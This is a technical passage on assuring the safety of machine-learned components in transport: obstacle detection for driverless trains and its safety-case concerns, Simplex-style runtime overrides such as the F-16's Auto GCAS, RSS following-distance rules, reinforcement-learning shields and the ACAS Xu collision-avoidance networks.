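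One way to choose is to look at how well human drivers do. A common rough figure is one error in 1,000 hours, which would make the detector's target comparatively strict. But Thomas and Conrad cite a 2024 study in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, because they often cannot see an obstacle in time or stop once they have seen it. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) collects figures for how far away drivers notice things, which range from 147 to 600 metres for an adult-sized target and from 106 to 320 metres for a child-sized one.

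These distances allow a fairer comparison than a single error rate does. A driver who notices a child at 106 metres cannot stop a train that needs 200 metres. A detector that misses the child does only slightly worse, because the driver would at least have slowed down and sounded the horn. If the driver would have noticed the child at 320 metres, they could have stopped in time, so the same miss by the detector could be fatal. A test against human performance would therefore have to compare driver and detector on the same obstacles, at the same speeds and in the same light, and count the collisions each would have prevented.

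## The safety case for a driverless regional train

Before a train runs without a driver, an assessor will want a full argument that it is safe, of which a miss rate is only one part. The German project safe.trAIn worked on such an argument for a regional train at GoA 4 from January 2022 to March 2025. Siemens led the project with 16 partners, including three inspection companies and the national standards body. The budget was €23 million, according to Railway News' *Driverless Trains* (2022).

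Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß explain in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* that the partners wanted a prototype and a worked demonstration of how the safety argument would go, not a complete safety case. The partners tested mostly in simulation, because test runs on working lines are hard to arrange. The prototype had to find people on the track and objects large enough to endanger the train. It used neural networks to find these and the track itself, and further software to merge the networks' results with data from other sensors.

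### Twenty-two concerns

The team based its argument on EN 50129 and had to add what the standard leaves out about AI. It listed properties of AI that could make a system unsafe, which it called AI safety concerns, and tried to show that each was under control. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Specialists pick the concerns that matter for the train and break each one into concrete goals. They turn every goal into a "verifiable requirement" that the system either meets or fails, and collect the evidence at the stage of development where the concern arises.

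The list for the regional train has 22 entries. The table groups them by the kind of evidence that Zeller and Schnitzer report.

| Evidence | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Measurements on the data or the network | Biased data, inaccurate labels, unrepresentative data, badly divided training and test data, over- and underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness |
| Reviews and documents | Inadequate ODD, poorly planned performance requirements, missing documentation, too little transparency, untrustworthy data sources, poorly understood data, poor design choices |
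| Established software practice, or tests on the real hardware and track | Integration problems, hardware problems, problems with operational data |
| Nothing the project could show to be sufficient | Synthetic data, corner cases, uncertainty, data drift |
| None needed | Concept drift |

Concept drift means that the right answer changes over time. Zeller and Schnitzer set it aside because humans will not evolve during the life of a train. That is true of people, but the kinds of objects they leave on the track can change in that time. Shared electric scooters, for example, appeared in European cities within the working life of trains that are still running.

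### The track detector

Schnitzer and colleagues work through three of the concerns for one component, a network that marks each pixel of a camera picture as track or not track. They measure its performance by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels marked as track by both the network and the label / pixels marked as track by either

The label is the correct answer that a person has drawn on the picture. If the label marks 1,000 pixels as track, and the network marks 900 of them and nothing else, the IoU is 0.9.

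Labels can be wrong. One annotator may mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track, and the network then learns a muddle of the two. The team set three goals: a sound labelling process, a measurement of how much harm wrong labels do, and an automatic search for wrong labels. For the first goal, annotators have to pass a test on the labelling guideline. For the second, an inspector must review more than x% of the labels, and engineers deliberately spoil a copy of the labels, train the network once on each version and compare the results on correctly labelled test pictures:

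|IoU(trained on accurate labels) − IoU(trained on spoiled labels)| ≤ ε

A small difference means that errors of this kind do little damage. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the values of x and ε to a team of AI, safety and railway specialists, because the effect of a component's score on the safety of the whole train may be unclear. In the example above, the IoU is 0.9 whether the 100 missing pixels are scattered harmlessly along the edges of the track or make up its entire far end, where a fast train most needs to look for obstacles.

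The second concern is synthetic data. Real pictures of people in front of trains are scarce, so engineers simulate them or alter existing pictures. One requirement is that the network's average IoU on real and synthetic pictures differs by no more than a set amount. A bad detector can meet this requirement, since one that scores 0.5 on both has no gap. The other requirement is that the network's neurons respond to simulated pictures much as they do to real ones. Checking either requirement takes real pictures, which are missing for the situations that made simulation necessary.

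The third concern is robustness. The team excluded deliberate attacks, which its risk analysis had judged negligibly unlikely. It then required a minimum score for each difficult condition in the ODD, such as rain, dust on the lens or poor light. Engineers create most of these conditions by altering real pictures, so the robustness evidence depends on how realistic the alterations are. Zeller and Schnitzer hold that existing methods can settle the concern about robustness but not the one about synthetic data, although robustness partly depends on synthetic data.

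### What stayed open

Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication that had adequately dealt with the gap between synthetic and real data, and safe.trAIn did not do so either. Corner cases, which are rare and difficult situations within the ODD, were still an open problem. Engineers first need a way to find them, and they also need a monitor on the train that reliably recognises scenes unlike anything in the training data. The literature described suitable monitors for data drift, where conditions on the line gradually move away from those in the training data, but nobody had applied them to this train.

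Zeller and Schnitzer write that the project did not address the fourth open concern, uncertainty. Meller and colleagues, however, describe handling uncertainty as a core principle of the design, which carries each sensor's uncertainty through to the final decision. Both accounts can be right if the design included uncertainty estimates but nobody showed that they were reliable.

All four concerns cast doubt on whether good test results will hold on the real line. A measured miss rate is of little use until somebody resolves that doubt. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not estimate the probability of harm.

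Röhrig (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, reports on the inspection company TÜV Rheinland's assessment of the example safety case. The company was a partner in the project, so it had little reason to be harsh. Early tests showed that the system did not detect obstacles well enough for its intended use, and the safety case was "in many respects" not yet convincing. The assessors questioned the team's choice of thresholds and whether the tests were numerous and representative enough. They also criticised the use of heat maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a network, because different people read them differently. Nobody had examined the software tools used for training, many of which belong to class T3, and it was unclear whether the combined detectors performed better than the individual ones. Röhrig still considers the general method promising if a future team applies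 it more thoroughly.

The safety report also gained an extra chapter, numbered 2½, for dangerous faults that tests revealed but engineers could not remove without risking new ones. Recording these faults is honest, but an assessor must still decide whether a train with them is acceptable.

Approval is still possible, because the "not recommended" grade in EN 50716 allows justified exceptions. Röhrig warns, however, that a learned component would also miss many of the standard's other requirements, such as those on development activities and documents. No ready-made set of substitute measures exists, so the supplier would have to show that the measures it chooses are effective enough for the required SIL in its own application. The assessor's work then shifts from checking conformity to expert judgement, and the result for one train does not transfer easily to another.

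### AutomatedTrain

A second German project, AutomatedTrain, avoided most of these problems by choosing a much easier journey. Its trains run empty between the sidings where they are parked and the station where their service starts or ends. The project ran from July 2023 to September 2026 under DB InfraGO, Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company, with eight partners and €42.6 million of public money.

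Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), a handbook from Deutsche Bahn's digitalisation programme, describes tests on two trains. At Siemens' test centre in Wegberg-Wildenrath, a Mireo regional train prepared itself for service and drove from the siding area to the platform without a driver. Its detection system monitored the track throughout and could brake for obstacles. On the public Stuttgart S-Bahn network, a second train carried a Bosch detector in shadow mode, where it ran without controlling the train.

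According to Siemens' press release *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, the project demonstrates that "fully automated driving in open rail systems is feasible". The published results support a narrower claim, because the driverless runs they describe took place at a test centre and the Stuttgart detector never controlled the train.

Four limits make the task easier:

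| Limit | What the obstacle detector no longer has to handle |
|---|---|
| ETCS in Full Supervision mode | Other trains, which ETCS keeps apart |
| No level crossings | Cars, lorries and cyclists crossing the line |
| No passengers | Injuries on board from a collision or sudden braking |
| At most 40 km/h | Obstacles more than about 100 metres away |

With these limits, the engineers could leave the learned component out of the safety argument. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025), the plan was to use no AI or machine learning in safety-relevant functions, partly to simplify approval. Depending on where an object is on the track, the system reacts with the horn, the normal brake or the emergency brake, without trying to tell a person from a branch.

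The drawback is that the train may stop for something harmless. To reduce false alarms, the system compares what it detects with a digital map of signals, masts and other fixed equipment. An error in the map or in the train's position could make it ignore a real obstacle, which again raises the problem of checking railway data. After stopping for an obstacle, the train does not restart by itself. Staff in the control centre decide what to do, because a person can currently judge the situation faster and more reliably.

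The project followed the first five phases of the EN 50126 life cycle, with the inspection company TÜV Süd as independent assessor. In the fifth phase, engineers divide the safety requirements among the subsystems, and validation and acceptance of a finished product come later.

### From 40 to 160 km/h

A train that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops in a distance of v²/2a, so four times the speed means 16 times the distance. The table uses a = 0.7 m/s². Its last column shows how wide a person half a metre across would appear at the stopping distance in the camera from the free-track example, which has a focal length of 2,000 pixels.

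| Speed | Stopping distance | Width of a person in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 88 m | 11 pixels |
| 80 km/h | 353 m | 3 pixels |
| 120 km/h | 794 m | 1.3 pixels |
| 160 km/h | 1,411 m | 0.7 pixels |

A two-second reaction time adds 22 metres to the stopping distance at 40 km/h and 89 metres at 160 km/h. A longer lens would make the person larger in the image, but it would not show what is round a bend or over a hill. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) reports a small long-range test of current technology, in which a detector trained on the OSDaR23 recordings failed to find a green signal 400 metres away.

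Speed also affects whether a train can do without a learned component. At 40 km/h, a train loses little time by stopping for every object. A passenger train at 160 km/h can't practically brake for every plastic bag, so it probably needs a system that can tell a bag from a child.

### Widening the operating conditions

A supplier can use the ODD to start where its evidence is strongest and extend the service later. If a detector is reliable up to a distance d, the highest speed from which the train can stop in time, ignoring reaction time, is

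v = √(2ad)

A detector proven to 200 metres in daylight and 100 metres in rain would allow about 60 km/h in daylight and 43 km/h in rain. Meller and colleagues describe the general idea that when conditions become too difficult, the train must slow down, get human supervision or stop running automatically. They developed a standard vocabulary for such conditions, which became DIN DKE SPEC 99004. *VDE Schlussbericht safe.trAIn* (Heusinger, Serifsoy and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the project's results, with a companion document on terminology.

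Limits on a train's speed and location are much easier to enforce than some others, because the railway already has trusted equipment that measures both. A rule such as "no fog thicker than in the test data" needs a monitor that recognises unfamiliar conditions, and safe.trAIn could not show that such a monitor works. Early stages should therefore depend on limits that conventional equipment can check. Extending the ODD also takes effort each time. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues point out that if drift makes retraining necessary, engineers must also manage the change to the ODD, which is slow and expensive.

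Bosch's engineering company, a partner in AutomatedTrain, plans to offer low-speed automation and driver assistance first and faster systems later. There is no single agreed timetable, but the German projects suggest a plausible order:

1. A person drives the train remotely in a depot. Alstom (2026) reports the first such run of a commuter train on a works track, in Munich in January 2026.
2. AI assists the remote driver. RemODtrAIn, which builds on both safe.trAIn and AutomatedTrain, is developing obstacle detection as a support system and will try it with an ICE 4 high-speed train at the Cologne-Nippes depot, as described in Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn's *Konsortium entwickelt sichere Fernsteuerung mit KI-basierter Hinderniserkennung für den Betrieb im Bahndepot* (2025). The project has Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn among its partners and €17 million in funding.
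3. Empty trains run without a driver at up to 40 km/h, as at Wegberg-Wildenrath.
4. Empty trains run faster and pass level crossings, so the detector must handle road users and longer distances.
5. Trains carry passengers on open lines with ETCS, the case that safe.trAIn studied.
6. Trains run on lines without ETCS and must read the signals as well. The ARTE project has tested highly automated driving with signal and obstacle detection for such lines, according to *Hochautomatisierte Zugsteuerung für Bahnstrecken ohne ETCS* (2025).

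The largest step is from the third stage to the fourth. It removes the limits that made a simple detector sufficient, and the four open concerns return with the learned component.

Expansion could also proceed route by route. *Milestone Determination* argues for this because a line's layout rarely changes and human drivers learn each route separately. Its experiment offers only modest support, since it consisted of 25 simulated runs on one English route and predicted a driver's use of the controls, without detecting obstacles. The idea is still attractive for safety cases because a supplier could test every bend and platform on a short line, although it would have to collect new evidence for the next one.

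### As good as what?

At each stage, somebody has to decide how safe is safe enough. The safe.trAIn limit of 1% missed obstacles is an absolute target. Meller and colleagues derived it from event trees, which start with an obstacle on the line and trace the possible outcomes and their probabilities. They found that a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year.

At one obstacle a year, a 1% miss rate means one missed obstacle per train per century, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A thousand trains would miss ten a year. The hourly rate per train falls in the SIL 1 band of the table used for signalling, yet Meller and colleagues equate the target with SIL 2. This is probably because IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has a separate scale for functions needed no more than once a year, on which SIL 2 means that a function fails 0.1% to 1% of the times it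 is needed. The freight-train assessment assumed two obstacles or spells of bad visibility a day, about 730 times as many, so we learn very little by comparing the two targets by SIL alone.

A detector can also be compared with a human driver. Two earlier German projects laid the groundwork for this comparison. ATO-Sense used a simulator to measure how well drivers notice obstacles, and ATO-Risk studied how much risk would be acceptable if a driverless train had to be at least as safe as one with a driver. How good a detector must be to match a driver depends on the train's speed. At 40 km/h, even the shortest distance reported for noticing an adult, 147 metres, leaves room to stop, so the detector has to be very good. The longest reported distance, 600 metres, is too short at 160 km/h. A driver who brakes at once still hits the person at about 121 km/h, so a detector that only matched the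 driver would save hardly anyone.

Comparing average miss rates is not enough either. A tired driver may overlook something anywhere, whereas a network may fail every time in one rare situation. An average can hide such a failure, as Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) also warn in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*.

AutomatedTrain aims for safety comparable to current operations. This standard covers the whole railway, so a fence or a lower speed limit could make up for a weaker detector. But it is hard to apply to a new system because railways mostly judge safety from past accidents. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2025) found this attitude in interviews with eight British railway workers and union safety staff. A line counts as safe after it has run for a long time with few casualties, so this approach can't show that a new system is safe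 before its first run. The interviewees preferred technology that assists drivers to technology that replaces them, as might be expected of people recruited through the drivers' union. One said that closing a railway pushes people into cars and raises the overall risk. Too strict a standard for driverless trains could have the same effect if it kept a line closed for lack of drivers.

The EU's common safety method for assessing risk, Regulation 402/2013, accepts established codes of practice, comparison with a similar system, or an explicit estimate of the risk. A 2015 amendment set rates for technical failures that could lead directly to a fatal accident, of 10⁻⁷ per hour if very few people would be affected and 10⁻⁹ per hour if many would. No established code exists for learned obstacle detectors, and safe.trAIn chose the explicit estimate.

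Meller and colleagues say that ATO-Risk confirmed their SIL 2 target. Siemens Mobility led that project and TÜV Rheinland took part, so the confirmation was not independent. Röhrig also found some of ATO-Risk's method unsuitable for safe.trAIn. The method gives credit for safeguards that staff test at regular intervals, which is reasonable for parts that wear out but does not help with a blind spot that a network has had since training.

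An explicit rate seems the most useful of the three because tests can show it to be wrong. Each speed and type of obstacle should have its own rate, and the train should do at least as well as a human driver wherever a driver could have stopped.

### Who authorises the train

Under the EU's rail interoperability directive, a new train needs an authorisation before it can enter service. If the train will run in several member states, the EU Agency for Railways issues it. If it will run in only one, the applicant can apply to either the agency or the national safety authority, which in Germany is the Federal Railway Authority. An existing train fitted with new equipment may need a new authorisation if the change could reduce safety.

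The authorities rely on others for some of the checks. A notified body examines whether the train meets the EU's technical specifications, and an independent assessment body reviews how the applicant has dealt with the risks. The train operator needs its own safety certificate and must check that the train is compatible with the route. Röhrig concludes that the common safety method and the standards EN 50126 and EN 50129 still apply unchanged to the complete system when some of its components use AI.

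Most of the duties that the EU's AI Act of 2024 places on high-risk systems do not apply directly to trains covered by the interoperability directive. This qualifies the claim by Lefebvre Renard and colleagues that many railway applications count as high-risk under the Act and so face strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. The Act puts rail, along with aviation and cars, on a separate list of sectors that have their own approval systems. The European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future technical rules for AI safety components in trains.

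In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest. The proposal left rail on the separate list, so the new date would matter more to makers of lifts or medical devices than to train makers.

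## Aircraft and cars with a proven override

ETCS brakes a speeding train, so its guarantee holds whatever the driver does. Engineers can treat an untrusted learned controller the same way by adding an override, a trusted controller that takes over before the vehicle crosses a safety limit. Unlike the checkers placed after neural networks, which examined answers about a picture, an override monitors where the vehicle is heading and always has its own manoeuvre ready.

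### The Simplex design

The basic version is called Simplex. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its parts:

- The primary controller does the normal driving or flying. Nobody has to trust it, and it may be a person or a neural network.
- The backup controller can carry out a simple recovery, such as full braking.
- The monitor watches the state of the vehicle and the primary controller's commands.
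- The switch passes on either the primary controller's command or the backup's.

A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The monitor therefore needs a stricter test than "no collision so far". It uses a safe set C, which contains only states from which the backup can prevent a collision for ever. With x for the state (here distance and speed), the invariance condition is

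x(0) ∈ C ⟹ x(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ 0, with the backup in control

At each step, the monitor predicts the state F(x, u) that would follow from the primary controller's command u:

if F(x, u) ∈ C, pass on u; otherwise, use the backup

The proof is by induction, as for the toy interlocking. The vehicle starts in C, every accepted command leads to another state in C, and after a rejection the backup keeps it in C. The proof does not depend on how the primary controller chooses u, so engineers can retrain that controller without repeating the proof.

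Suppose a car's brakes slow it at 5 m/s². From speed v it stops in v²/10 metres, so C contains every state in which the wall is at least that far away. The monitor checks ten times a second, and a faulty network keeps outputting a command to accelerate at 2 m/s².

| Distance and speed now | Predicted distance and speed | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43.00 m, 20.0 m/s | 40.99 m, 20.2 m/s | 40.80 m | Accept |
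| 40.99 m, 20.2 m/s | 38.96 m, 20.4 m/s | 41.62 m | Reject and brake |

The car stops 19 centimetres from the wall.

Passengers would not enjoy this, and Hobbs and colleagues describe a gentler method that replaces the switch with a filter. The filter picks the command closest to the one the primary controller wanted, subject to a limit that tightens near the edge of C. Let h = 10d − v², where d is the distance to the wall, so that h is zero at the edge. One simple limit is

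dh/dt + h ≥ 0, which here means acceleration ≤ h/(2v) − 5

A car travelling at 20 m/s must not accelerate at 60 metres, must brake at 2.5 m/s² at 50 metres, and must brake fully at 40 metres.

For a car and a wall, C can be written in one line. An aircraft has many more variables, and engineers often cannot calculate its full safe set. Instead, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends in a small set of states known to be safe, such as standing still. The backup can then be untrusted too, because if it fails to find a new manoeuvre that passes the check, the vehicle follows the last one that did. However, long simulations are more sensitive to noise and modelling errors.

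### Sensors, timing and brakes

The margin is only 19 centimetres, so the car hits the wall if the sensor reports it half a metre too far away. If braking starts a tenth of a second late, the car travels another two metres. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it reaches the wall at about 32 km/h.

The usual remedy is to prove invariance for a whole range of conditions. If braking can be anywhere between 4 and 5 m/s², the safe set must be calculated for 4, and a car at 20 m/s has to stay 50 metres from the wall instead of 40. The guarantee then covers a wet road but not an icy one. A wider range restricts the primary controller more, so engineers cannot assume the worst case for every condition.

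### Automatic ground collision avoidance

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

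Auto GCAS is a Simplex system with no learned component, in which the pilot is the primary controller. Lockheed Martin developed it with NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). The system constantly predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery began now. When that path touches the mapped terrain plus a buffer, the system rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at 5g, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground. According to AFRL, it relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. The guarantee therefore depends on stored data, much as the ETCS guarantee did at La Milesse.

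The requirements ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third, because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots do so.

The team needed to define a needless pull-up. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An intervention is not a nuisance if waiting another 1.5 seconds would have been too late. At the student's rate of descent, 1.5 seconds is about 1,350 feet. This criterion limits how early the system may act. Hobbs and colleagues say only that the acceptable rate of false alarms is very low, without giving a figure.

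Auto GCAS also stays passive during landing and refuelling, at very low speed, and when a subsystem it needs has failed. This is sensible when a pilot is flying, because the aircraft is then as safe as it was before the override was added. If a neural network replaced the pilot, a failed sensor could leave the aircraft under the control of an untrusted network alone. A learned controller would therefore need a second recovery system that works without the failed part.

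Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both accounts are undated, so the total may now be higher. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that flying a working aircraft into the ground, the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent, causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

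AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of these deaths, but twelve rescues are too few to confirm that. Even with no failures in service, twelve rescues would establish with 95% confidence only that the system works at least 78% of the time. A 2% failure rate would also exceed the 1% limit that safe.trAIn set for missed obstacles, although the system is still a large improvement on having no override.

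The system is in service on more than 600 American F-16s and has been on the F-35 since 2019. The US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Israel's F-16s will get it too, as NEWSru.co.il reported in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) puts the cost at tens of millions of dollars.

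### The standard for unmanned aircraft

Auto GCAS protects a human pilot, but the same design could make an AI autopilot acceptable. The current standard for this design is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which the American standards organisation ASTM wrote mainly for unmanned aircraft. It lets a designer use a "complex function", such as a neural network, that has not gone through the normal aviation process. But the monitor, the switch, the recovery functions and an input manager that checks incoming data must all meet the assurance level required by the aircraft's safety assessment.

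The designer also has to work out where the override protects the aircraft. If recovery function i works in the set of states Rᵢ, and monitor j can detect trouble in the set Mⱼ, the coverage is

D = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Suppose a drone's only recovery is to land at once, and its only monitor needs GPS. Over a crowded city, the monitor can detect trouble, but the drone has nowhere to land. A deep, empty canyon has room to land, but without GPS the drone cannot detect when it needs to. Both places are outside D, so the designer must ensure that the drone relies on the override only inside D.

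ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. It only recommends that they set an acceptable false-alarm rate, and lets them choose the number. Once an aircraft is certified, the supplier can update the complex function with less re-approval, which is attractive to anyone who retrains networks often.

Compliance with the ASTM standard is not certification. When ASTM wrote it, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US government report on work up to September 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify AI in aircraft.

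An aircraft's overrides can also conflict with each other, for example when a drone is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at the same time. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most critical danger first, so it may avoid the ground by crossing the airspace boundary. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs much more to develop.

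### A safe distance on the road

Cars share the road with other drivers, so a car's safe set has to include assumptions about what those drivers will do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, makes these assumptions explicit. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an RSS rule as a condition paired with a "proper response" that avoids a collision if the condition is true when the response begins. In Simplex terms, the condition defines the safe set and the response is the backup.

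For a car following another in the same lane, the response is to brake, and the condition is that the gap exceeds

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2bᵣ) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, bᵣ is the least it will then brake, and b_f is the hardest the front car can brake.

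Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, bᵣ = 4 and b_f = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car speeds up to 21 m/s before it responds, covering 10.25 metres. It then needs 441/8, or 55.1 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 400/16, or 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which takes two seconds to cover at 20 m/s.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most:

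| Assumption | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |

The rear car's braking has the largest effect. If the car keeps the 40.4-metre gap but its worn tyres limit braking to 3 m/s², it can hit the stopped front car at 38 km/h. The theorem would still be correct if a supplier chose optimistic values to make its cars drive less cautiously.

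### What proofs of RSS have found

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies RSS formally and finds that the safe distances are exactly right under their assumptions. They prevent collisions, and any shorter distance, even by a hair, allows one. The proofs again use invariants. For two cars approaching each other in one lane, at positions x₁ and x₂, the invariant is

x₁ + v₁²/(2b) ≤ x₂ − v₂²/(2b)

This means the point where the first car can stop is never beyond the point where the second can. Braking preserves this condition because a braking car's stopping point does not move.

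Intersections are harder because paths cross. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presents the first framework for proving Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules for them. In experiments, a condition found with the framework was safe without being overly cautious. However, the proof shows only that the response is safe if it starts in time. The full safety claim also needs a second premise, which may be too strong to hold in real traffic.

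Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the rules as having an assume-guarantee structure, in which each car's guarantee rests on assumptions about the others. A car that follows carefully will not run into the car ahead, but a lorry can still hit it from behind.

The formula also needs correct distances and speeds. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) contrasts a self-driving car with a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. The drone's override can get the drone's position from conventional navigation, but the car's override needs the positions of other road users and usually depends on a neural network to find them.

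The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona shows how this can fail. The car first detected a pedestrian walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it killed her. At 20 m/s, it would have been 112 metres from her. But the system kept changing her classification, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A distance rule would have had no reliable estimate of her speed. The proof shifts the safety problem from driving decisions to perception, where it is still unsolved.

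### When stopping is not safe

An override can keep a vehicle safe without stopping it, as long as there is a set of safe states that the vehicle never has to leave. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in clear airspace for a fixed-wing aircraft and a safe orbit for a spacecraft. Circling gives the crew or a ground controller time to find a better plan, but the aircraft is in danger if it runs low on fuel. The state therefore has to include fuel, and the safe set can only contain states with enough fuel to reach a runway.

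Dense traffic is worse because other drivers can push a car out of its safe set, where an override can only try to reduce the damage. Suppose a car cuts in 15 metres ahead of the one in the RSS example, which needs a gap of 40 metres. Both are travelling at 20 m/s, and the car in front immediately brakes at 8 m/s². Even if the following car responds exactly as RSS requires, it may hit the other car with a speed difference of about 42 km/h. RSS would hold the other driver responsible, but people in both cars could still be injured.

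Keeping a gap large enough for every possible cut-in would make the car unusable, since other drivers would keep filling the gap. Designers therefore have to assume some limit on how other drivers behave. They can test that assumption against recorded traffic but cannot prove it.

Emergency braking is the obvious backup, and the United States will require it on all new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that it is enough for self-driving cars. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing systems did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions. An oversensitive override also distorts normal driving, because the primary controller has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger it. Stopping can be hazardous too. In San Francisco, stopped robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews.

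### Shields for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions and learns from rewards. It may choose dangerous actions during training and even afterwards. A shield is an override that blocks such actions, using a model of how the environment responds to each one. It can limit the options the controller chooses from, or replace a dangerous action after the controller has chosen it. The shield in KI-LOK replaced the controller's choice when it stopped trains at known signals.

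If a system must never reach a bad state, a shield can keep every controller safe without ever interfering with one that is already safe. But it is often impossible to rule out bad states entirely, for example when a gust of wind might always blow a drone into a tree. Engineers then accept a small probability of failure. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that in this case no shield can both keep every controller safe and never interfere with one that is already safe.

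In a simple version of their argument, a robot enters a left or right corridor with equal probability. Each corridor has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the permitted crash probability is 50%. A robot that takes only the left shortcut or only the right one meets the limit, but one that takes whichever shortcut it reaches always crashes. When a robot reaches the left shortcut, the shield cannot observe what it would have done in the other corridor. If the shield allows both shortcuts, the robot that takes either one still crashes every time. If it blocks one of them, it interferes with a robot that would have met the limit anyway.

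Many existing shields avoid the problem by checking only whether each action adds too much risk. Heck and colleagues show that this doesn't guarantee any overall level of safety, because small risks add up. If a shield allows a 1% risk at each of 20 steps, the total risk can reach about 18%.

The proposed shields track the robot's history and enforce one acceptable combination, such as allowing the left shortcut and always blocking the right. They keep the overall risk below the limit and, in the experiments, blocked far fewer actions than the other safe designs. Their main weakness is that they may need a large record of past situations and actions before they become permissive.

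A shield also needs a model small enough to analyse. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that leaves everything irrelevant to safety out of the model. The tool can also treat chance events as moves by an opponent, so that the guarantee holds however the modelled environment behaves. For controllers without access to the full state, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, split the problem into smaller models that share information, because computing a shield for the whole problem takes too long.

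Somebody still has to supply the model. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) presents a method that instead learns a safe set from data, for a restricted class of systems. The method starts from a small set that engineers already accept as safe. It uses some of the data to propose a larger set and separate data to test it. It enlarges the shield only if the test succeeds. The guarantee is a probability because the evidence is statistical. For a train or aircraft, the model most needs checking near the edge of the safe set, where collecting data could be dangerous.

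## Proofs about the neural network in aircraft collision avoidance

An override can keep an aircraft safe without anyone analysing the neural network that flies it. Engineers can also prove properties of the network itself if it is small and its inputs are measured quantities such as distance and speed. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

### From a lookup table to 45 networks

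ACAS Xu advises an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its designers calculated the best advice for a very large number of situations and stored the results in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that the table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for a certified aircraft computer. Engineers therefore trained 45 small networks, which need less than 3 MB in total, to reproduce the table's advice.

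Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). The aircraft follows the advisory with the lowest score.

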